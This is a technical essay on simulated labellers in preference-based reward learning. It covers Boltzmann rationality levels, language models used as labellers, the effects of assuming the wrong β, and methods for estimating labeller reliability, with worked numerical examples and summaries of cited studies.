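The Boltzmann and Gaussian labellers behave almost identically except when the gap between the two options is wide, and then both rarely err. An experiment would therefore need a very large number of easy comparisons to tell them apart.

The Gaussian column depends on how one reads the published setting, 1.55. In the paper's formula, this is the standard deviation of the error in each answer's reward, so the error in the gap between two answers' rewards has a standard deviation 1.41 times as large. But the paper's Gaussian settings are consistently 1.6 to 1.8 times its Boltzmann temperatures, about the ratio expected if 1.55 were the standard deviation of the error in the gap. The table uses this second reading. Following the formula as printed would probably give a noise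 rate of about 25% instead of 20%.

Sun, Shen and Ton's worked example has the same problem. Their noise rate of 32.5% is correct if the difference in reward between two answers has a standard deviation of 1. But they say the standard deviation is that of a single answer's reward, which would make the noise rate 27.5%.

Calibration only holds for comparisons with reward gaps like those in the sample. Sun, Shen and Ton generated ten answers per prompt and built two datasets, one from the two middle-ranked answers and one from the best and the worst. A labeller with the same β makes far more mistakes on the middle-ranked pairs. The gaps can also change during training, because a robot's policy produces different clips as it improves. A learner that seeks out close comparisons will also raise the noise rate of any Boltzmann labeller.

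It makes sense to hold β fixed when comparing two ways of choosing questions, because the same person would answer both sets and would err more on the harder one. When comparing two kinds of error, it makes more sense to hold the noise rate fixed, since otherwise one labeller may do more harm simply by making more mistakes.

### Language models as labellers

Researchers can also simulate a labeller by asking a language model which option is better, instead of writing a formula for errors. Nobody has chosen this labeller's reward function, so it has no β to set. Researchers can only make it more or less reliable, then measure how often it disagrees with a reference such as a known reward function, a stronger model or a group of people.

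AlpacaFarm was an early example of using simulated labellers for chatbot training. Dubois and colleagues made 13 labellers by giving different prompts to three OpenAI models, GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003. They told one of the GPT-4 labellers to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. They showed the two answers in random order, because the models often favoured the first, and sampled the labels at a temperature of 1.

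AlpacaFarm then flipped 25% of the labels by replacing a random half of them with coin tosses, which are wrong half the time, so only the other half needed paid labels. It added this noise because a single GPT-4 prompt was more consistent than people are, and training on its labels did not reproduce a problem seen with human labels, where too much optimisation made the chatbot worse.

Later work controls the error in several ways. The simplest is to label with models of different strength. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) takes its labels from a weak and a strong reward model, and from GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Choosing labellers this way ranks them roughly by ability but doesn't set their noise rates.

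Li, Kethireddy and Das measured those rates for three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can interpret images, on two simulated tasks with known rewards. In CartPole, the learner balances a pole, and in the soccer task a robot arm moves a ball into a goal.

| Model size (parameters) | Noise rate on CartPole | Noise rate on soccer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 45.8% | 46.3% |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | 35.6% |
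| 72 billion | 0.8% | 29.6% |

The largest model was nearly perfect on one task and wrong almost a third of the time on the other, so model size is a poor substitute for a noise rate. Most of the errors were on pairs of similar images, as the Boltzmann formula would predict if similar images have similar rewards. Others had different causes, such as the goal hiding the ball. On CartPole, the agent learned from the smallest model's labels but failed with labels flipped at random at the same error rate, so the pattern of errors may matter as much as their number.

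A second way to add error is to raise the model's sampling temperature. If the model replies with a single token, A or B, its choice follows a logistic formula much like the Boltzmann one, but with the difference between its scores for the two tokens in place of the reward gap. Those scores reflect how confident the model is, which may have little to do with how much better one option is. A temperature of 0 removes the random variation but not any consistent mistakes, so it doesn't correspond to an infinite β.

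A third way is to give the model a persona, a short description of the person it should imitate. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) tests eight personas on Llama2-13B at five sampling temperatures from 0 to 0.8, though they label single texts instead of comparisons. Personas mainly change what the labeller prefers, so they are useful for simulating differences in taste. But when a persona disagrees with the gold model, the disagreement may reflect different preferences rather than lower rationality. It is also unclear how well models can imitate particular people. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), the simulated individuals did not significantly outperform always predicting a person's most frequent label.

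Researchers can work around the weaknesses of each method by using several. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, tested a system that uses a few comparisons to find the answer a user likes best. They first tested it on food suggestions scored on spiciness and on how plant-based they were, with both Boltzmann-rational and error-free labellers. They then used GPT-4o-mini with personas at temperature 0 as the labeller, and finally 960 people.

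The paper's Boltzmann labeller has a rationality level, although the paper doesn't use that term. Each simulated user has a vector of two weights, one per feature. The vector's direction determines the user's taste, and its length, which is always 3, determines how reliably they choose. If the feature vectors of two answers are never more than 1 apart, as the paper's theory assumes, the answers' scores differ by at most 3, and the labeller picks the higher-scoring one at most 95% of the time.

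### What a paper needs to report

To rebuild a simulated labeller, another team needs:

- the true reward function, including the exact version of any gold model, and the typical size of the reward gaps
- every setting, the formula it belongs to, and the order in which the program applies the steps
- how the researchers chose the comparisons, and the noise rate on the labels they actually trained on
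- whether skipped comparisons use up the budget, and whether a repeated question gets a new answer
- for a language model, its exact version, the full prompt, the temperature, the order of the options, and what happens when it refuses to choose.

The appendix of *To Go Far, Go Together* is a good model for the second item. It lists the five errors in order, with a formula for each and a table of settings. The main text of B-Pref gives the Mistake labeller a 10% chance of flipping a preference, but the appendix lists 0, a slip that would make the labeller identical to Oracle.

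The last item can change the labels considerably. Dubois and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes rated neither answer as better, so they made words such as "Neither" and "Both" less likely in its replies. Another team using the same prompt without knowing this would get fewer usable labels.

Publishing the labels themselves is the safest option, particularly when they come from a commercial model. OpenAI shut down Davinci003 in 2024, so nobody can now rerun the four AlpacaFarm labellers that used it.

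## What goes wrong when the learner assumes the wrong rationality level

Assuming the wrong β is harmless if one labeller gives all the answers and the learner is free to scale its rewards up or down, because the mistake then only rescales the rewards. It does harm when something else fixes their scale. In the experiments so far, overestimating β has usually done more harm in such cases than underestimating it.

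### When the error only changes the units

The answers reveal only the product of β and the reward gap, so with enough data the learner arrives at

learned gap = true gap × (actual β / assumed β)

Assuming the wrong positive β changes all the gaps in learned reward by the same factor, so the options stay in the same order. The exchange rates between features don't change, and neither does whether a gamble is worth taking. A robot that simply maximises the learned reward therefore behaves the same way whichever positive β the learner assumes.

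Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the matching result for learners that watch someone perform a task. If the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann formula at any positive β, a learner that assumes a different positive β still ranks every possible policy correctly, given unlimited data. The guarantee no longer holds if the learner assumes that the demonstrator never makes mistakes, which is the limit as β grows without bound. Any mistake the demonstrator makes can then lead the learner to the wrong behaviour.

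The size of the rewards does matter in language-model training, because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength τ, training on the learned reward multiplies each answer's probability by

exp(true reward × actual β / (assumed β × τ))

Assuming the wrong β has the same effect as learning the correct rewards but changing the penalty's strength from τ to τ × assumed β / actual β. Overestimating β fivefold therefore makes the penalty effectively five times as strong, and assuming half the actual β halves its strength. In the earlier example with a gap of 1 and τ = 1, the better answer should end up 2.7 times as likely as the other. If the actual β is 1, it ends up only 1.2 times as likely when the learner assumes β = 5, and 7.4 times as likely when it assumes β = 0.5.

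Underestimating β is the riskier mistake here, because it weakens the penalty and leaves the model freer to exploit errors in the reward model. But a team that chooses τ by trying several values and checking the results will unknowingly correct for a wrong β.

### When something else fixes the scale

A learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule starts with some idea of how large the rewards are, so it can't freely rescale them to offset a wrong β. The learner in the earlier example thinks either A or B is better by 1. If it assumes β = 5 when the actual β is 0.5, one answer makes it 99.3% sure of something that is only 62% likely to be true. If it makes the opposite mistake, it is only 62% sure when it should be 99.3% sure.

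A limit on the rewards causes a different problem. Suppose the learner can't assign a reward gap larger than 1, the actual β is 5 and the assumed β is 1. To explain the labeller's consistency, the learner needs gaps five times their true size. Every true gap above 0.2 is therefore capped at 1, and the learner can no longer distinguish a mild preference from a strong one.

With several labellers, a single assumed β can be right for one person and wrong for another. Suppose an expert with β = 5 compares medical answers, a crowd worker with β = 0.5 compares writing style, and the true gap is 0.5 in both cases. A learner that assumes β = 1 for everyone will estimate a gap of 2.5 for the medical answers and 0.25 for style. It will then treat medical quality as ten times as important as style, only because the expert was more careful.

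Having both people answer every question doesn't solve this. Their pooled answers favour the better option 81% of the time when the true gap is 1, and 91% of the time when it is 3. Whatever the value of β, a single Boltzmann labeller would produce those two figures only if the larger gap were 1.6 times the smaller one, rather than three times.

The same problem arises when one person gives several kinds of feedback. Someone may be good at comparing two robot movements but clumsy at demonstrating one with a joystick. If the learner assumes the same β for both, it gives the demonstrations too much weight, the comparisons too little, or both.

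### One large contradiction against five small ones

In the examples with two equal and opposite possibilities, a wrong β changes how confident the learner is but not which possibility it favours. When the gaps differ in size, a wrong β can also change which possibility the learner favours.

Suppose the learner is choosing between two reward functions, H1 and H2, which it considers equally likely at first. They make predictions about two pairs of options, X and Y:

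- Under H1, option A is better by 3 in pair X and by 0.5 in pair Y.
- Under H2, option B is better by 0.5 in both pairs.

The labeller chooses B once in pair X, then A five times in pair Y. They have made one large mistake if H1 is true, or five small ones if H2 is true.

To compare H1 and H2, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the six answers under each. At an assumed β of 0.5, under H1 the choice in X has probability 0.182 and each choice in Y has probability 0.562, so the product is 0.182 × 0.562⁵ = 0.0102. Under H2 it is 0.562 × 0.438⁵ = 0.0090. The learner's belief in H1 is 0.0102 / (0.0102 + 0.0090), or about 53%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β and adds the average gap in each pair, weighted by the learner's beliefs. A positive gap means the learner would choose A.

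| Assumed β | Belief in H1 | Average gap in X | Average gap in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 1.36 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 48% | 1.18 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 8% | −0.21 | −0.42 |

Given the same six answers, a learner picks A in both pairs if it assumes β = 0.5 and B in both if it assumes β = 5.

A high β can change which reward function scores higher, because the learner expects answers to agree with the reward function and gives almost no credit when they do. When β is low, an agreement raises a reward function's score about as much as an equally large contradiction lowers it. H1 has five agreements worth 0.5 each and one contradiction worth 3, for a total of −0.5. H2 has one agreement worth 0.5 and five contradictions worth 0.5 each, for a total of −2, so H1 scores higher. When β is high, only the contradictions matter. They add up to 3 for H1 and 2.5 for H2, so H2 scores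 higher.

The learner could avoid the problem if it could rescale the reward functions. H1 with all its gaps divided by ten fits the answers exactly as well at β = 5 as the original H1 does at β = 0.5. But here the learner can only choose between two reward functions of fixed size, so it has to explain the mistake in X some other way.

Conflicting answers like these are also much more common from careless labellers. If H1 and H2 are equally likely to be true, a labeller with β = 0.5 gives this set of answers about 1% of the time, compared with about once in 800,000 times for a labeller with β = 5. A learner that overestimates β will therefore often get conflicting answers, where its mistake matters, while one that underestimates β will mostly get consistent answers, which favour the same hypothesis at any β. I think this difference in how often the answers conflict explains the asymmetry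 better than the size of the error does.

### Testing the asymmetry

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested wrong values of β in a simulated navigation task. An agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal in the corner. Each of the four colours has its own reward, which the learner has to work out. The squares of the four rewards always add up to 1, so the learner can't compensate for a wrong β by making them all larger or smaller.

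The simulated person followed the Boltzmann formula and gave one of three kinds of feedback. They compared two paths, demonstrated a path, or chose when to stop the robot along a path it had planned. The learner received only five pieces of feedback, updated its beliefs over 1,000 candidate reward functions, and planned a route using the average of those beliefs. Ghosal and colleagues scored the route by its regret, scaled so that 0 is as good as knowing the true rewards and 1 is no better than moving at random.

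One study compared three values for the assumed rationality level, β. These were a default of 1, the actual value, and a value fitted to separate answers for which the rewards were known. When the simulated person was very noisy, the default did much worse than the fitted value, which did about as well as the actual one. When the person was more rational than the default assumed, all three had similar regret. This held for all three kinds of feedback. In a follow-up with seven real people, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the interface made difficult, but made no clear difference with comparisons.

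Underestimating β did make the learned rewards less accurate, even though the routes were about as good. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that this is because adding a constant to every reward can leave behaviour unchanged. That can't fully explain the result in a task that ends at a goal, where a constant reward per step can change whether the agent hurries. Another likely reason is that a low β leaves the learner's beliefs spread over many reward functions. Averaging these functions gives rewards that are too close to zero, which increases the error but doesn't necessarily change which colours look best.

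### How far the three propositions reach

Ghosal and colleagues support the finding with three propositions. All three suggest assuming a low β, but each is weaker than it first appears.

**Underestimating β can make a learner overestimate reward gaps, even when the labeller is perfect.** Suppose the true gap between A and B is 0.5, a rival reward function puts it at 3, and a perfect labeller picks A ten times. At an assumed β of 1, the true function gives each answer a probability of 0.62 and the rival gives it 0.95, so after ten answers the rival fits about 70 times better. A labeller with a β of 1 would often pick B if the gap were only 0.5, so ten answers without a mistake fit a larger gap better. The proof that the true reward function fits a perfect labeller's answers best at any assumed β is wrong because it considers only the reward of the chosen option and omits the part of the formula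 that compares it with the alternatives.

A more limited version of the claim holds when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights have a fixed overall length, and the questions evenly cover every direction of difference between options. For any question, the log-probability of answering A minus that of answering B is β × gap. The average fit is then the sum of a term that is the same for all weights of that length and a term proportional to how closely the weights line up with the true ones. With plenty of data, the true weights therefore fit best whatever β the learner assumes, whether the labellers are noisy or perfect. With a fixed scale, a wrong β can still cause errors, but mainly when the data are scarce or the questions uneven. Both conditions are present when the learner gets only five pieces of feedback on a coloured grid.

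**The learner becomes more confident as the assumed β rises, though not always steadily.** At β = 0 the learner learns nothing from an answer, and at a very high β it rules out every reward function that the answer contradicts. The proof covers these two extremes for a single answer, when all reward functions start out equally likely. Between the extremes, confidence can fall when answers conflict. In the example with H1 and H2, belief in H1 is 50% at β = 0, rises to about 53% near β = 0.4, and returns to 50% near β = 0.86. Above that, the learner becomes steadily more confident in H2.

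Whether a labeller's mistake misleads the learner depends on how the size of the mistake compares with all the evidence against the other reward functions. The probability of a mistaken answer under the true reward function falls exponentially as β rises. If the true gap is 3, that probability is 18% at β = 0.5 and about 3 in 10 million at β = 5. But some of the answers also contradict the other reward functions. H2, for example, also loses probability exponentially because of its five small contradictions.

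None of the propositions compares the harm from overestimating rationality with the harm from underestimating it, so the evidence for the asymmetry comes mainly from the experiments. The propositions also don't cover what the learner does next. When the learner chooses its own questions, underestimating how well someone compares paths can lead it to ask for worse demonstrations instead of comparisons.

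### The same pattern with demonstrations

A more recent experiment found a similar asymmetry. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a method that learns from demonstrations by estimating how good each action is in each situation and how uncertain those estimates are. In gridworlds, they simulated demonstrators at four levels of β, from almost random to almost perfect. For each demonstrator, they trained the learner assuming each of the four values of β in turn. They repeated this with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, using 30 random seeds.

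With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a β below the actual one. With more data, the results depended more on the assumed value. Across the experiment, a slight underestimate seemed better than an overestimate.

I would be cautious about treating this as advice to underestimate β on purpose. An exact Bayesian learner with accurate starting beliefs loses the least reward on average when it uses the actual β, so lowering it shouldn't help. The benefit may come from the approximations that make the method fast, or from how the experiment measures success. The experiment compares the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner give to the best action, which depend directly on β, and doesn't measure how much reward the learner would lose.

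Both experiments found an effect in the same direction, but they used small simulated worlds and provide little evidence about training a language model on a large set of comparisons. A low guess of the rationality level seems safer when the learner is Bayesian, has little data and uses a fixed reward scale. However, the rescaling argument is a reason to worry about guessing low when training applies a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model.

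### When the formula itself is wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the labeller follows the Boltzmann formula and that the learner is wrong only about the value of β. Real people don't follow the formula exactly, and some departures that look tiny can matter more than a large error in β.

Even occasional misclicks can badly mislead a learner that assumes too high a rationality level. Suppose a labeller chooses almost perfectly but hits the wrong button 1% of the time. When two options have a reward gap of 3, a learner that assumes β = 5 expects a mistake about 3 times in 10 million. A single misclick on such a comparison therefore shifts the odds by a factor of about 3 million away from the true reward function and towards one that strongly favours the option clicked by mistake.

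"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that 10% of answers are random, which limits this damage because the probability of an answer never falls below 5%. In the example with H1 and H2, adding this assumption raises the belief in H1 at β = 5 from 8% to 99.9%, because one large mistake is now a plausible misclick, while five small ones in a row remain unlikely. At β = 0.5 the belief only rises from 53% to 54%, since a learner with a low β already expects mistakes. Allowing for misclicks can therefore matter more than getting β right.

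Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an arbitrarily small error in the learner's model of a demonstrator can lead it to infer a badly wrong reward function. Their proof applies to demonstrations with a continuous range of actions.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A hidden parameter, also between 0 and 1, determines whether they prefer low numbers or high ones. The learner assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann formula, and they do, with one exception. If their parameter is below 0.001, they are a billion times more attracted to numbers in one extremely narrow range than the formula predicts. The range can be so narrow that they still hardly ever choose from it, so the learner's model is almost exactly right. But suppose the range is around 0.9 and the learner sees a choice from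 it. The learner concludes that the person likes high numbers, when the choice is strong evidence that they like low ones.

Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator contrived, and they prove a more encouraging result for better-behaved ones. It requires the log-probability of each choice to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. Then, on average,

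squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choices and those the model predicts, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving this divergence halves the upper limit on the squared error, so any improvement to the model lowers that limit.

The usefulness of the guarantee depends on c. For a comparison with one unknown gap, the curvature is β²p(1−p), the same quantity as the Fisher information. If the gap could be anything up to 3, the factor 2 / c is about 44 at β = 1 and over 260,000 at β = 5. At high β, the guarantee is therefore almost useless, even with a very good model of the labeller. With several unknown weights, a single comparison doesn't meet the condition because it carries no information about some combinations of them, but a varied set of comparisons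 could meet it as a whole.

Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. In one test they trained a program to imitate ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. They then changed the learner's model of the player in steps, from a near-perfect player towards this imitation. The learner's error fell as the model improved, and they saw no sign that a small flaw in the model caused a very large error. These tests were fairly easy because the learner had to find only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad.

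Some simulations are less favourable to the standard model. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that the learner did far worse when it assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10 than when it had a correct model of the simulated people's biases.

### What counts as a small error

Whether a modelling mistake is harmful also depends on how one measures the difference between two reward functions. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the functions' parameters. By that standard, assuming the wrong β is a serious error because it makes every reward too large or too small, even when the robot's behaviour doesn't change.

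Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that such distances between reward parameters can mislead in both directions. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without changing which policies are better. Reversing the sign of very small rewards barely changes the parameters but makes the best policy the worst. They instead use a distance that ignores scale and is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Under this distance, a wrong β causes no error, as in their earlier proof.

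Other mistakes do badly by this measure, including an error in the discount rate, which describes how much less a person values rewards that come later. Skalse and Abate show that any error in the assumed rate, however small, can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. For example, a reward function might give a large bonus for entering a room and take it back, adjusted for the delay, when the agent leaves. The two cancel at the right discount rate and have no effect on behaviour, but at a slightly different rate they leave a remainder. If the bonus is large enough, that remainder outweighs all the other rewards.

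Hong and colleagues reach a milder conclusion about the discount rate because they assume that the data determine a single reward function and that the curvature condition holds. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including ones with huge bonuses that cancel out, which few people would have in mind. They note that excluding such functions might avoid the problem, provided the true reward function isn't among them.

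They also prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann one, can guarantee a good result after an arbitrarily small change in what the person does. For example, at β = 1, someone who is almost indifferent chooses A 50.25% of the time if its reward is 0.01 higher than B's, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 lower. A change of half a percentage point therefore reverses the learned preference. Because the distance ignores scale, it counts this reversal as a complete failure, though very little reward may be at stake.

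The guarantees are much stronger if the learner only has to find the best policy, not rank the others. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows that a Boltzmann learner with unlimited data can then find the best policy from any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if serious mistakes are no rarer than minor ones. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), leaves bounds on the error from finite data to future work, and Ghosal and colleagues found the harm from a wrong β in that finite-data setting.

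These theorems concern demonstrations. Comparisons of short clips avoid one of the problems, because a clip can show the agent entering the room without leaving it. A hidden bonus then changes the clip's total reward and affects the labeller's answers. Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann comparisons between clips of every length, at a known β, rule out such bonuses, but comparisons between complete episodes do not.

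## Estimating how rational a labeller is

Researchers who don't want to guess β have to estimate it from the labellers' answers. The most direct method needs questions with known rewards, which are hard to get. Methods that need less information also recover less, and a group of labellers who differ from one another may not share a single β.

### Calibration on known rewards

A calibration question is a comparison whose reward gap the researcher knows. Suppose the gap is 1 and a labeller picks the better option 80% of the time. The odds of a correct answer are then 4 to 1. Under the Boltzmann formula, these odds equal exp(β × gap), so β = ln 4, or about 1.39.

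When the gaps vary, the researcher looks for the β that makes the whole set of answers most probable. This maximum-likelihood estimate is the β with the highest total, over all the answers, of

β × reward of the chosen option − log(exp(β × reward of A) + exp(β × reward of B))

Each term is the logarithm of the probability of one answer. Ghosal and colleagues use the same formula for demonstrations and for stopping a robot, where the logarithm covers more than two options.

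Estimating β precisely takes many answers. The Fisher information from one answer is gap² × p(1−p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. For the labeller with β = 1.39 and a gap of 1, the standard error is 0.56 after 20 answers and 0.25 after 100. As with estimating a gap, the best questions are those the labeller gets right about 92% of the time. Even with these, reducing the standard error to 10% of β takes about 230 answers.

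If the labeller gets every question right, the estimate of β is infinite. This can easily happen in a short test. Someone with β = 3 has a 38% chance of a perfect score on 20 questions with a gap of 1. A learner that assumed an infinite β would treat any later mistake as impossible. Researchers can avoid an infinite estimate by including closer comparisons, or by starting with a prior that makes very high values of β unlikely.

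Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to 20 pieces of simulated feedback, five for each of four known reward functions. They report a mean error of about 0.05 or 0.06 for each kind of feedback. By the formula above, the standard error from 20 comparisons is at least a third of β, so we would expect errors this small only from very noisy labellers.

### The study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also estimated how rational real people were, by showing seven people, aged 21 to 58, how many points the reward function gave each colour of tile. For each of five reward functions, the participants compared five pairs of paths and demonstrated five paths. The comparisons had no time limit, and the screen listed how many steps each path spent on each colour. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations awkward. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and the agent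 kept sliding in its last direction if they were slow.

The team fitted each person's β to their feedback on four of the reward functions, then used that β to learn the fifth. Leaving out each reward function in turn gave 35 trials. The benefit over assuming β = 1 was clear for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The evidence was strongest when the learner could select the type of feedback (p = 0.0001), since it can then use comparisons for people whose fitted β indicates that they demonstrate badly.

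Seven people is a small sample, and their 35 trials aren't independent, because each person contributed five. If the significance test treated the trials as independent, as the paper's error bars do, the p-values are too low.

The study also measured how well people apply a scoring rule they can see, which is mostly arithmetic. Someone could do that very well and still be inconsistent when judging which of two chatbot answers is kinder. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes researchers can "incept" a reward function into a person's head. Even within one simple task, a β fitted under one reward function may not fit another. In their simulations, β stayed about the same across reward functions for short-sighted demonstrators but varied for those who were too optimistic about what would happen.

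Money can provide known gaps in value between options without labellers having to learn a scoring rule. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, study a grid operator that uses comparisons to learn what it costs households to shift their electricity use. They assume that each household's β is known and set it to 1. The scale of the cost estimates matters because the operator adds them up across households. If a household's actual β is 0.5, the operator will estimate its costs at half their true value and ask it to shift too much of its use.

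The operator could estimate β by varying the payment for one of the two schedules. Suppose a household chooses the less convenient schedule half the time for an extra €2 and 73% of the time for an extra €3. The household then values avoiding the inconvenience at €2, and its β is 1 per euro.

### Comparing labellers on shared questions

Researchers can compare labellers without knowing the rewards by asking them all about the same pair of options. Freedman and colleagues take the logarithm of each labeller's odds of choosing the better option, which equals β times the difference in reward between the two options. A labeller who is right 80% of the time has log-odds of 1.39, and one who is right 60% of the time has log-odds of 0.41. The difference in reward is unknown but the same for both, so the first labeller's β is 3.4 times the second's.

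Freedman and colleagues tested this in 100 simulations with two labellers, one nearly random (β = 0.01) and one more rational (β = 1). They rescaled the estimates so that the larger one was 1, and found a mean squared error of 0.061, which they consider accurate. But the rescaling makes the more rational labeller's estimate exactly right whenever the two are in the right order, so most of the error falls on the nearly random one. A mean squared error of 0.061 means a typical error of about 0.25, when that labeller's true value is 0.01. The estimates are good enough to tell the two labellers apart, but not to measure how unreliable the nearly random one is.

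A labeller's accuracy depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on β, which is easy to overlook. The same paper treats three ways of detecting COVID-19 as labellers and uses published accuracy figures to derive β values of 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a PCR test. When two options differ in reward by 1, labellers with these values would be right 59%, 79% and 93% of the time. But the rewards in the experiment range from 0.5 to 8, and at a gap of 7.5 even the survey would be right 94% of the time. The simulated tests therefore seem to have been much more reliable than the real ones.

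Joint estimation extends the idea from one pair of options to a whole dataset. The learner treats the rewards and every labeller's β as unknown, and looks for the combination that makes all the answers most probable. A simple method alternates between fitting the rewards with the β values fixed and fitting the β values with the rewards fixed, until neither changes much.

In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) propose a joint method for labellers who share a reward function. It recovers the ratios between the labellers' β values from their choices alone, without calibration questions. They also report better performance in a task where an agent built its policy from the learned rewards.

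A small example shows why only the ratios can be recovered. Suppose two labellers answer the same questions about A, B and C many times:

| Labeller | Picks A over B | Picks B over C |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 73% | 88% |
| Careless | 62% | 73% |

The careful labeller's log-odds are 1 for the comparison between A and B and 2 for the comparison between B and C, while the careless labeller's are 0.5 and 1. The careful labeller must therefore be twice as rational, and the gap between B and C must be twice the gap between A and B. But the answers don't determine the size of either the gaps or each labeller's rationality, β, because they depend only on β × gap. The β values could be 1 and 0.5 with gaps of 1 and 2, or 2 and 1 with gaps of 0.5 and 1.

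The researcher can fix the scale by setting one labeller's β to 1, by fixing the overall size of the rewards, or by adding calibration questions. The ratios between labellers' β values are often enough, because they determine the relative weight of each person's answers.

The labellers' questions must overlap, or at least depend on the same features. If an expert compares only medical answers and a crowd worker compares only writing style, the expert's consistency could be due to either a high β or large gaps in medical quality, and no amount of data would distinguish the two.

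### Repeats, response times and agreement

Asking a labeller the same question twice is an easy way to check how rational they are. Someone who picks the better option with probability p gives the same answer both times with probability p² + (1−p)². Researchers can therefore estimate p from how often the answers match, then use p to estimate β × gap. The estimate will be too high if people remember their first answer.

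A labeller who scores exact repeats of a request consistently may still score it differently when it is reworded. In the PluriHarms data on harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of requests that meant the same thing. The same person's scores for the two requests differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language.

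Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions, rewording them, changing the order of the options and asking several questions about the same value. None of these checks detects labellers who understand the instructions differently. If one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every check.

Response times are an ambiguous sign of rationality. A slow answer can mean that the options are close in value, or that the labeller gathers more evidence before choosing. A labeller's faster answers therefore suggest a larger gap between the options, but a labeller who answers faster than other people may have a lower β.

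Agreement between labellers can reveal how accurate each of them is, even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose all the comparisons are equally hard and people err independently. If two labellers are right with probabilities p and q, then

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

Suppose three labellers, Ana, Ben and Cal, compare the same pairs. Ana and Ben agree 74% of the time, Ana and Cal 58%, and Ben and Cal 56%. If all three do better than chance and make mistakes independently, Ana must be right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 60%. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which tends to push these estimates up because everyone gets the easy ones right. Shared mistakes also push them up.

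A labeller with unusual values can look irrational when rationality is measured by agreement with the majority. Suppose half the questions depend on accuracy and half on length. One labeller agrees with the others about accuracy but prefers long answers, while they prefer short ones. However careful this labeller is, they will agree with the majority only about half the time, so a learner that estimates β from agreement will set theirs near zero and ignore their answers. Asking the same questions again can distinguish this labeller, who will give the same answers, from a careless one, who often won't.

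Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with education, seniority or cultural background, so a system that prefers "rational" labellers might rarely ask people from some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates for such correlations and setting fairness limits on how questions are divided among labellers.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Dropping inconsistent raters from a dataset can change the conclusions drawn from it. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters tended to give harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

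Part of this pattern may come from the scoring scale. A person who scores nearly everything close to 100 looks consistent whether or not they read carefully, because their scores vary so little. Narrow majorities can also flip when any group of raters is removed, so the 18.6% needs comparing with the effect of removing the same number of raters at random.

It is also unclear whether filtering improves the labels. Some of the people removed may hold more permissive views but express them inconsistently, and filtering would remove those views along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering or weighting improves a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a team couldn't use those traits to screen for it when recruiting.

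### Why one β cannot describe a mixed pool

Most datasets combine answers from many people. Suppose half the labellers have β = 0.5, like the crowd worker in the earlier example, and half have β = 5, like the expert. They all share the same reward function. The table shows how often the pool picks the better option, and the β that a single labeller would need to match it.

| Gap | β = 0.5 | β = 5 | Pool | Matching β |
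|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 62% | 57% | 2.72 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 92% | 74% | 2.12 |
| 1 | 62% | 99.3% | 81% | 1.44 |
| 3 | 82% | over 99.99% | 91% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 100% | 99.7% | 0.57 |

On very close comparisons, the pool behaves like a single labeller with β = 2.75, the pool's average. As the gap between the two options grows, nearly all the errors come from the careless half, so the β that matches the pool's error rate falls towards 0.5.

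Calibrating the whole pool on one size of gap therefore predicts the wrong error rate for other sizes. A researcher who used questions with a gap of 1 would estimate β = 1.44 and expect errors on 1.3% of comparisons with a gap of 3, but the pool would get 9% of them wrong.

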